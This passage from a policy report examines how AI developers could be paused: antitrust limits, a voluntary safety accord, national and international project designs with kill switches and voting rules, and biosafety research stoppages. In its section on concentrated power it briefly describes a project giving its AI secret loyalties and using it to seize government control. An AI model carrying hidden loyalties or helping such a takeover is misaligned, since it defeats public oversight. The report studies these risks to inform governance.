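Having fewer developers would not solve this problem, because even two rivals need an agreement to pause. Only a developer with no domestic rivals can pause without an agreement. This gives a single laboratory or a sole national champion a legal advantage over a network, but a government can give a network the same protection by requiring its members to pause.

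Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because cheap engineering might be dangerous. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing the safety benefits of an AI slowdown against the harm to competition. Others think the rule of reason can already accommodate genuine safety work. Most of the experts oppose a special exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

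The companies have asked for more than guidance. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that they want to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already expressed similar doubts. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

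Even a sympathetic administration could not remove the risk by itself, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports one such case, nine days after the chief executives' statements of 12 September. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, but companies may have to defend themselves soon after making them.

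Antitrust law leaves developers more room to cooperate on safety work that stops short of a pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Courts already apply the rule of reason to qualifying organisations that develop technical standards. Developers could probably use such an organisation to agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, even if they needed a law to make everyone stop when a model fails the test.

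### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

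None of this limits how fast the companies develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it contains no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A speed limit would have conflicted with the administration's aims. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A speed limit might also have exposed the companies to antitrust claims, since a voluntary limit is still an agreement between rivals and the President's signature does not make it a legal requirement.

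Better audits could lead companies to do more safety research, but Gan calculates that competition would cancel part of the gain. If all three laboratories in the model use 25 per cent of their compute for safety instead of 5, the added safety leads them to raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

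The accord covers five of the six companies that would probably have to join a six-month pause, all except Moonshot. Its text allows for Congress to write the four layers into law later, but such a law would still let each company decide how fast to develop AI. To slow the race, Congress would also have to limit capability research.

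## Deciding whether to merge a country's developers into one project

A government that doubts its AI developers will agree to slow down could merge them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people can. The government could take direct control of development without nationalising the companies, though the result might be much the same.

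Merging developers into one project already has some official backing. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A merger meant to win a race might not make a pause any easier.

### What one project would gain

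A merged project would have no domestic rival to race. It would also need only one set of thresholds for stopping, whereas six separate companies would have to accept one another's tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a US National Project very dangerous, but says it might simplify a later halt by leaving fewer developers to coordinate. The project could also change course and build the technology needed to enforce a halt.

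A merger could also give the country a larger lead. In their note on whether there should be just one Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that faster development could reduce racing with China, because a country that is further ahead can slow down later with less risk of being overtaken.

The extra speed would come from pooling chips. The five largest American-owned developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Training compute is growing 4.6-fold a year, so that difference equals about ten months of growth. The gain in capability would be less than ten months, and it would come only once. But if nobody else sped up, even four extra months would let the United States pause for six months without Moonshot joining, since Moonshot was about three months behind in December.

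### What could use up the lead

Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond. It might centralise its own developers, possibly more efficiently than the United States, and try harder to steal American models. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

How strongly China would respond depends on what worries its leaders. In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note, one reader argued that the incentive to steal a model depends on how capable it is, regardless of who owns it. The reply was that a US government decision to pool everything and build AGI as fast as possible would be alarming in itself.

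Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they are right, a merger announced as a race could push China into racing. But some of China's alarm may arise even without a merger. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the stronger the claims about AI's catastrophic military effects become, the more reason China has to treat American laboratories as part of a national security project. China's small share of the world's compute also limits how much it could speed up, which Hadshar and Davidson list among the ways they could be wrong.

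Bureaucracy might slow the merged project too. Hadshar and Davidson count this as a drawback because it would shrink the lead over China, but some readers thought slower progress was the best reason to merge. One of them blamed centralised funding for decades of slow research on fusion power, while another replied that the field had lacked the necessary magnets and electronics. Even if bureaucracy slows a project, it is a poor substitute for a pause, because it delays safety research along with everything else and nobody can choose when it takes effect.

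Even a project with a comfortable lead might not use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a government justifies the merger as the way to beat China, its leaders may find slowing down politically harder at the crucial time.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

The United States started the Manhattan Project partly from fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but continued it after that danger had passed. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The project still tested its first bomb on 16 July, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that the scientists there had never worked harder to speed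 up the project than after the German surrender.

A single order could have stopped the Manhattan Project, because General Leslie Groves ran it and answered to the Secretary of War and the President. But all three had other reasons to finish. The war with Japan continued, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project had also cost nearly $2 billion, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt to expect relentless investigation if it failed. Some officials also hoped the bomb would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union.

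The Manhattan Project's secrecy excluded most of the people who might have asked whether to continue it. The government hid the project's funding from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Harry Truman became President in April 1945 and received his first full briefing less than two weeks before Germany surrendered. The committee that advised him that spring discussed how to use the bomb and assumed that the project would finish it.

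The comparison with AI is imperfect. Japan was still fighting, so the bomb project's leaders were not continuing merely out of habit. They also saw the bomb mainly as a danger to the enemy, whereas the AI developers who want a pause fear their own systems. But if China fell behind or agreed to stop, the leaders of an AI project could similarly find new reasons to continue, such as justifying the money spent or pursuing military uses. Congress could at least force a decision by setting a date when the project's funding would end unless lawmakers voted to renew it.

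Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He was gone by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the work. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The project lost one physicist from a workforce of more than 100,000, and his colleagues never heard the reasons that might have made them reconsider.

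In a 1985 essay, Rotblat explained why he thought the others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Resignations can slow a project if many people leave together or if those who leave are hard to replace. They can also warn outsiders if the people leaving are free to explain why. A secret national project would make both effects less likely. It would also leave cautious researchers with no other frontier employer in the country, whereas today they can move to a rival they trust more.

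### The objection from concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson think it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. They tentatively conclude that it would be bad, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. No other company in the West would have similar systems, or the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. The project's leaders could keep their best AI for themselves, since no competitor would push them to sell it. They could also give it secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of a small group, and use it to seize control of the government.

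A well-designed project would have some protections. For example, the law could ban it from political lobbying and require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a powerful project might persuade the government to drop these protections, or might ignore them, whereas competition between companies is harder to remove. A project able to ignore its legal limits could also ignore an order to pause.

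*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson are more optimistic because they think the government could probably regulate the race between several companies. Events since they wrote in 2024 give limited support to their view. For instance, the White House Accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

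They also put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the probability is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a pause.

One reply in the LessWrong discussion compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each draw carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 14 per cent after three draws and 26 per cent after six. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows even if everyone judges the danger correctly. The argument assumes that a single misaligned system could do more harm than several well-behaved ones could prevent. It also counts each project as one draw, although a single project that trained six different systems would draw six times.

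One of the note's authors countered that a single responsible company could help all the others by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. The critic had seen companies share little safety research that was useful in products, and doubted that they would give away such valuable knowledge. The author thought that a good example would probably outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

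The critic also argued that regulation strict enough to control the race would amount to centralisation, because one body would decide who could train which models. The paper, however, calls a system centralised only if one project does all the training, so several companies that need permission from one regulator would not count. This difference matters for a pause because a regulator that can refuse permission for the next training run can stop every company without owning a frontier model itself.

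In a later exchange, the author who had defended the note was more worried about racing, and still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. With two projects, only two companies would need to stop, and each could watch the other.

### National champions

A national champion would remain privately owned, but the US government already has ways to pressure AI companies. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The department later labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute was about how customers could use Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence that the government would use the same powers to slow research.

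The more a government relies on a national champion, the more it loses from a pause. In June, President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. As a shareholder, the government would gain a say in the company, but it would also lose money if a pause reduced the company's value.

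Champions can also protect themselves politically. Bostrom describes how American defence companies lobby, hire former officials and spread their factories across politically important districts. An AI company employs fewer people relative to its value, so it might instead resist a shutdown by warning that China would win. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is already making a similar appeal. Rendall and colleagues quote him in August 2026 on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that such arguments make any restraint on a company look unpatriotic, and that national monopolies do not necessarily make a country more competitive.

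A failing champion might be easier to stop. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. It notes that a new model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears, so companies have little time to earn back its cost. A coordinated pause would give all of them more time. A government could use this argument to persuade a reluctant champion, though a company that expected to overtake the leader would still lose from stopping.

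China's government has no single favourite model developer that a pause could ruin. Its clearest national champion is Huawei, and customers could keep using Huawei's chips to run existing models during a pause. But the government wants China's AI industry to succeed, and would probably resist a pause that preserved an American lead.

### International projects and their voting rules

Bringing other countries into a project could limit the power of its host government. Their involvement helps a pause only if they can order one, or at least keep paused work from restarting.

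Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, gives the most detailed plan. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and stop frontier training elsewhere in their territories. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the other founders would share 15 per cent.

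Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Pausing is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could start or refuse a pause whatever its partners thought, although a two-thirds majority would have to approve the project's general policy on safe development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project day to day to make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

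The partners would have physical ways to stop the work instead. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could halt the project over a danger that no other country believed was real. The founders would also hold parts of the encrypted model weights, if this proves technically possible, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them, so any four could keep a locked model out of use.

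The voting rules could weaken the partners further. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the founders' separate vote and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 per cent of the shares on offer to outsiders, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could make even major decisions alone.

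Belfield proposes a US-led partnership with allied governments and companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He considers making decisions by consensus, equal votes or votes weighted by funding, but expects the United States to reject all three to avoid being deadlocked or outvoted. The allies could object or leave. They would have some leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making equipment and Taiwan makes the chips. Withholding these supplies would slow the project's growth, but the chips it already had would keep working.

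A laboratory modelled on CERN would give smaller countries more power. Each CERN member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, although members try to reach consensus. The United States might refuse to join an AI laboratory where its allies could outvote it. Although rivals have worked together on particle physics, Belfield also thinks frontier AI is too important militarily for the United States and China to build together. Bostrom adds that founding such a laboratory would not close any competing companies.

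Under Bostrom's own model, open global investment, people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies. The host government could stop a company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. Foreign governments would vote as shareholders, and some might hold the digital keys Bostrom suggests to protect investors. If eight countries held keys and any six could halt the data centres by withholding signals, at least three would have to keep sending signals for the data centres to run. Using the keys to enforce a pause would need a separate agreement.

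The table supposes that the same nine countries disagree about a pause under each set of rules.

| Rule | Only the United States wants a pause | All eight partners want a pause, but the United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States (MacAskill) | Pause | Work continues unless a partner uses a kill switch |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders needed to pause | Work continues | Work continues |
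| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders needed to continue | Pause | Pause |
| The United States decides after consulting partners (Belfield) | Pause | Work continues, but partners may leave |
| One country, one vote (CERN) | Work continues | Pause |
| Order from the host government, or foreign keys (Bostrom) | Pause | Pause if six of the eight withhold their signals |

Adding pauses to MacAskill's list of major decisions would make them harder to start, because work would continue unless a large majority voted to stop it. To make pausing easier, the founders would have to require the large majority for continuing past a danger threshold. But then the United States alone, or any four founders, could hold up safe work over an unrelated quarrel.

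*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also makes stopping the default. Its council would start with the United States and China as members and would need consensus for any proactive decision. The treaty bans the dangerous work, so a deadlock would not restart it. If the same consensus rule governed a laboratory that was already training models, either country could prevent a pause.

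The United States could also pause first and negotiate afterwards. Under one proposal in the Forethought series, it would stop frontier development for a month once AI reached specified capabilities, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Even Moonshot probably could not catch up in a month, but that is very little time to write a treaty.

A worldwide project would need much more agreement than any of these plans. Finke warns that it could require unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, become powerful relative to any single member state. The members would therefore need to agree on voting rules and install any kill switches before the project had a system powerful enough to resist them.

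## Stopping a network of laboratories: the biosafety record

A government that leaves its developers separate still needs a way to stop all of them. Biology, whose laboratories form a federated research network, has the longest record of such stoppages. Since 1974, its laboratories have stopped work when scientists agreed to, when a funder withheld money, and when an operator or regulator closed a site.

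### How high-containment biology is organised

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for the most dangerous. BSL-3 laboratories handle microbes that spread through the air and cause serious disease, such as tuberculosis. BSL-4 laboratories handle viruses like Ebola, and their staff either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work with the virus inside sealed cabinets.

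An American laboratory can answer to three authorities. The first is its own institution's biosafety committee, which reviews experiments. The second is its funder, often the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH (2026) makes its biosafety rules a condition of its grants, so they apply only to institutions it supports. The third is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Any laboratory that holds one of several dozen listed germs and toxins must register with the programme and accept inspections, whoever funds its work.

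Other countries have their own regulators, many of them weak. Domestic Preparedness' *Integrating Research Labs into Emergency Response* cites a 2023 finding that only one of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high on governing research that others could misuse. No international body can order all these laboratories to stop.

Even the number of BSL-4 laboratories is uncertain. Koblentz (2023) told a congressional committee that 69 were operating, planned or under construction. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* gives 51 existing ones from the same mapping project, so the other 18 were planned or under construction. *Over 100 ‘BSL-4’ Bioweapons Labs Now Operate Worldwide, with More Under Construction* (2025), a blog post, reports the latest count, from the *Journal of Public Health*, as more than 100 operating in 34 countries. The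 post's title is alarmist, since a laboratory's containment level doesn't show that it makes weapons. Finishing all 18 would have raised the total only to 69, so the newer study probably also counts laboratories differently.

A list of BSL-4 laboratories would have been the wrong one for the best-known pauses, because the bird flu experiments that alarmed people in 2011 took place in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that nobody has a comprehensive list of BSL-3 laboratories. The people who arranged the pauses worked from scientists' names and grant records instead.

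### Agreement among scientists

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who led the field and had developed its main technique the year before.

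The letter asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. It set no end date and proposed an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to its risk, and that a few experiments remain off limits. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and did not propose replacing them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

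No breach of the 1974 moratorium is publicly known. Nobody inspected laboratories, but a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results, which removed much of the reason to try.

Commercial interest grew soon afterwards. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, less than two years after signing the letter. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many said they would follow them. In early 1977, a university team in San Francisco that was racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it as safe for that purpose. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The first attempt breached the guidelines rather than the moratorium, which had already ended, but it suggests that restraint became much harder once a valuable product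 was at stake.

The second moratorium concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would suspend such work for 60 days, though other flu research continued. The signatories came from several countries, including the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and China.

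Sixty days was too short for governments to decide what to do. The World Health Organization held a meeting in February. The NSABB, the advisory board that reviews such research for the US government, met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the two papers (NSABB, 2012). Both papers came out by June, but the moratorium continued because governments were still writing rules. It ended on 23 January 2013, after a year and three days, when 40 researchers declared that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not yet settled its own. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, dates the American funding framework to 21 February 2013, so scientists with US funding had to wait another month.

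No signatory is known to have broken the 2012 moratorium either, but they gave up fairly little by joining it. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments that mattered most to their careers, and showing restraint may have helped them to publish. Most of the signatories also ran their own laboratories, so signing was close to ordering the work to stop. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not stop their companies in this way, because most of them do not decide what their employers train.

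### Withholding money

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped releasing new funds for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such research is harmless. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer prompted the pause, although none involved gain-of-function research.

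The government had less control over work in progress than over new grants. In its answers to common questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped work funded by contracts, but that work under existing grants was "subject to a voluntary pause". A scientist with a grant could in principle have carried on, at the risk of displeasing the agency that would decide on their next grant.

Sources disagree about how many projects the pause covered. NIH first identified 18 that might fall under it and asked the lead scientists to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that 18 letters went to 14 institutions, but could not establish which projects finally stopped. The University of Minnesota infectious disease centre CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reports that NIH let seven studies continue two months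 into the pause, five on MERS and two on flu. A shorter Congressional Research Service note (2025) gives the same totals of 18 projects affected and seven exempted.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, gave higher figures when the pause ended. He said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a New York Times article reposted by Infowarrior. If both sets of figures are right, NIH added three projects to the list and exempted three more flu studies after December 2014. The share of projects exempted before the pause ended was 39 per cent on the earlier count and 48 per cent on Collins's.

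The rules allowed an exception when the head of an agency found research urgently necessary for public health or national security. The MERS studies included work on giving mice the disease, which researchers need to do to test treatments. These exemptions may well have been sensible, but they show how a broad stop covers less once people look at individual projects. AI developers would probably request similar exemptions, for instance to train a model that defends against hacking.

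From the start, the pause did not bind scientists without federal money, and the government could only encourage them to join. It did reach some laboratories abroad, because NIH also funds foreign scientists. WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reports that Fouchier's NIH-funded work in the Netherlands was on hold for years. But a European or Chinese funder could have paid for the same experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that it is difficult to know how much private work exists, so nobody knows how much escaped the pause.

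Even federally funded work could fall outside the definition. NIH concluded that a bat coronavirus project it supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not meet the criteria. In one experiment, researchers gave a bat virus spike proteins from other coronaviruses, which help a virus attach to cells. Defenders of the decision argue that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. Critics think the pause should have covered the work. The rule depended on what scientists expected an experiment to do, which left room for honest disagreement as well as evasion. A limit on training compute would be easier to apply, because a developer knows how much it plans to use before a run begins.

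The government had planned to finish its review in 12 months, but the pause lasted 38. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing proposals to create or use enhanced viruses that might cause a pandemic. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Kawaoka planned to propose experiments that the pause had prevented. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert at Johns Hopkins University, would have preferred the framework to be working before the pause ended. The framework never covered much research. NIH later reported that the reviewers had considered two proposals, and no other department set up a similar process.

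### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025, President Trump again used federal funding to restrict research, with an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function work. The order was much broader than the 2014 pause, covering any infectious agent or toxin and seven kinds of result, including resistance to drugs. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June, NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries with inadequate oversight, suspend it everywhere else, and accept no requests for exceptions. Institutions had 12 days, until 30 June, to search their own NIH-supported projects for any such work the agency had missed.

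NIH staff disagreed about which projects to include. In a statement reposted by OncoDaily as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had shortened the list of possible projects, and that the agency's deputy director made them submit the full one. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, found at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, 12 of them in the category that covers drug resistance, a central problem in treating the disease. In a letter, NIH's deputy director marked 172 more grants, on various subjects, for possible suspension.

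This failure differs from the one in 2014. An agency that asks scientists whether their work is dangerous may miss projects, while one that suspends everything that might fit the definition will also stop work on treatments. The wider list was at least quick to apply, but officials lacked a working review process, which could have let them release the harmless projects within weeks. The order required a new policy within 120 days, by early September 2025, but Reason (2025) reported in the middle of that month that the White House had missed the deadline.

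The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 20 July, permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends uncertain cases to a single independent review body. A lead scientist whose federally funded work might fall under the ban must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years.

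That penalty also gives the government some influence over privately funded work. A university that receives federal money must now look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year. A company that takes no federal money has no such duty. According to the policy, stopping all US research of this kind would need a new law, and a group of officials is to study the options.

The suspension was apparently still in force in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the policy's implementation date, but no news of NIH's requirements had appeared by the end of that month. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy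 defines its categories too broadly and will slow the country's response to outbreaks.

Ending a foreign grant also ends the funder's influence over the laboratory, which may then continue the work with money from elsewhere. A laboratory whose grant is only suspended has a reason to obey, because it hopes to get the money back.

### Stops that ran over time

| Stop | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
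|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until hazards were better understood; meeting planned for early 1975 | About 7 months | The Asilomar meeting |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year and 3 days | A statement by 40 researchers, once some governments had set rules |
| US funding pause, 2014 | 12 months | 38 months | A new review framework |
| US executive order, 2025 | New policy due in 120 days | Policy took 441 days; suspension apparently continuing | Nothing yet |

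Only the 1974 moratorium lasted roughly as long as planned. The scientists who declared it also organised the meeting that ended it, whereas the later pauses could not end until government departments agreed on rules.

Delays of this kind would matter more in AI. If a six-month AI pause overran by the same proportion as the 2014 one, it would last 19 months. Developers that had never agreed to stop could catch up in that time, which would give the companies in the pause a strong reason to leave before the rules were ready.

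### Closing a site

An operator or regulator can close a laboratory without settling what the whole field may do. In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that studies bioterrorism agents sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure laboratories, wrongly believing they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. CDC closed the laboratory on 16 June, three days after discovering the mistake. On 9 July, it closed its influenza laboratory, which had accidentally sent H5N1 to a poultry research centre. The centre had noticed the error in May, but CDC's leaders heard about it only in July.

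Two days later, CDC stopped all its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories from sending out biological material. Because CDC owned them, its director could do this with one order. Research inside the other laboratories could continue. CDC lifted the ban one laboratory at a time, after reviewing each one's procedures. The first, a tuberculosis laboratory, could send material again before the end of July.

In July 2019 an outside agency, CDC, suspended the registration that allowed the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to work with listed germs and toxins. This stopped all such work there, including research on vaccines and treatments. A flood in 2018 had damaged the plant that sterilised the institute's waste water with steam, and the institute had switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found leaks and mechanical faults in that system in June 2019. They also found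 staff who were not following some safety procedures. CDC allowed some of the work to restart on 22 November 2019 and lifted the last restrictions on 27 March 2020, eight months after the suspension.

NIH runs a separate high-containment laboratory on the same base. On 29 April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services told the laboratory's staff to stop work by 5 p.m. that day. A contractor had reportedly made a hole in a colleague's protective equipment. The department put the laboratory's director on leave, and officials locked the freezers that held the viruses and gave no date for restarting.

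| Site | Who closed it | Time from discovery to closure | What stopped | Time to reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, Atlanta, 2014 | Its operator | 3 days for anthrax; about 6 weeks for influenza | Two laboratories, and shipments from all CDC high-containment laboratories | First shipments within weeks, the rest in stages |
| Army institute, Fort Detrick, 2019 | The federal regulator | About a month after inspection | All work with listed germs and toxins | 4 months in part, 8 months in full |
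| NIH laboratory, Fort Detrick, 2025 | Its parent department | Unclear; staff had until the end of the day | All research in the building | No date given at closure |

Whether a stop order covers a laboratory depends more on who runs it than on where it is. The two Fort Detrick laboratories are neighbours, but the Army runs one and NIH the other, each with its own chain of command, so an order to stop one does not bind the other.

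Closures were the fastest of the three methods and required no one's consent. But operators closed particular sites because of accidents or broken safety rules, not because the results of a line of research might be dangerous. The closures therefore provide little evidence about whether an operator would close a laboratory that was working well.

### What would carry over to AI

| Method | Laboratories it reached | Laboratories it missed |
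|---|---|---|
| Agreement among scientists | Any whose head agreed, in any country and with any funder | Any whose head refused |
| US federal funding | Those with US government money, including some abroad | Those with only private or foreign money |
| Order from the operator | The operator's own | Everyone else's |
| Suspension of a registration | Any US laboratory holding listed germs or toxins | Foreign laboratories, and work with unlisted germs |

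Virologists could agree to a voluntary pause partly because their community was small, and frontier AI has a similarly small community. A six-month pause would need agreement from six companies, compared with the 39 scientists who signed in 2012. But company leaders answer to investors, and their companies would lose far more by stopping than the virologists did. Anthropic, for example, could use idle research chips to serve customers, but it would give up the chance to sell a better model. Recombinant DNA research may be a closer comparison, but scientists stopped that work before there was an industry to lose money.

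No funder has as much power over AI companies as NIH has over virologists. The nearest equivalent is the handful of companies that own most of the world's AI compute. They could cut off a customer faster than NIH can stop work by refusing a new grant. But they would lose the rental income, whereas NIH can spend the money it withholds on other research. Google and Meta would also have to stop their own frontier research.

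Unlike the funding pauses, a licence would apply to companies regardless of who paid for their research. The United States has no licence for frontier training that it could suspend as CDC suspended the Army institute's registration. Its temporary ban on Claude Fable covered only a product. Any licence would have to be issued to the developer and cover all its sites, because an AI developer can resume a training run at another site, whereas a virus laboratory cannot easily move its freezers and sealed rooms to another building.

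AI companies could also avoid the long delays by agreeing on the conditions for restarting before they stop. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, for example, developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Someone would still need the authority to decide whether a developer had met them.

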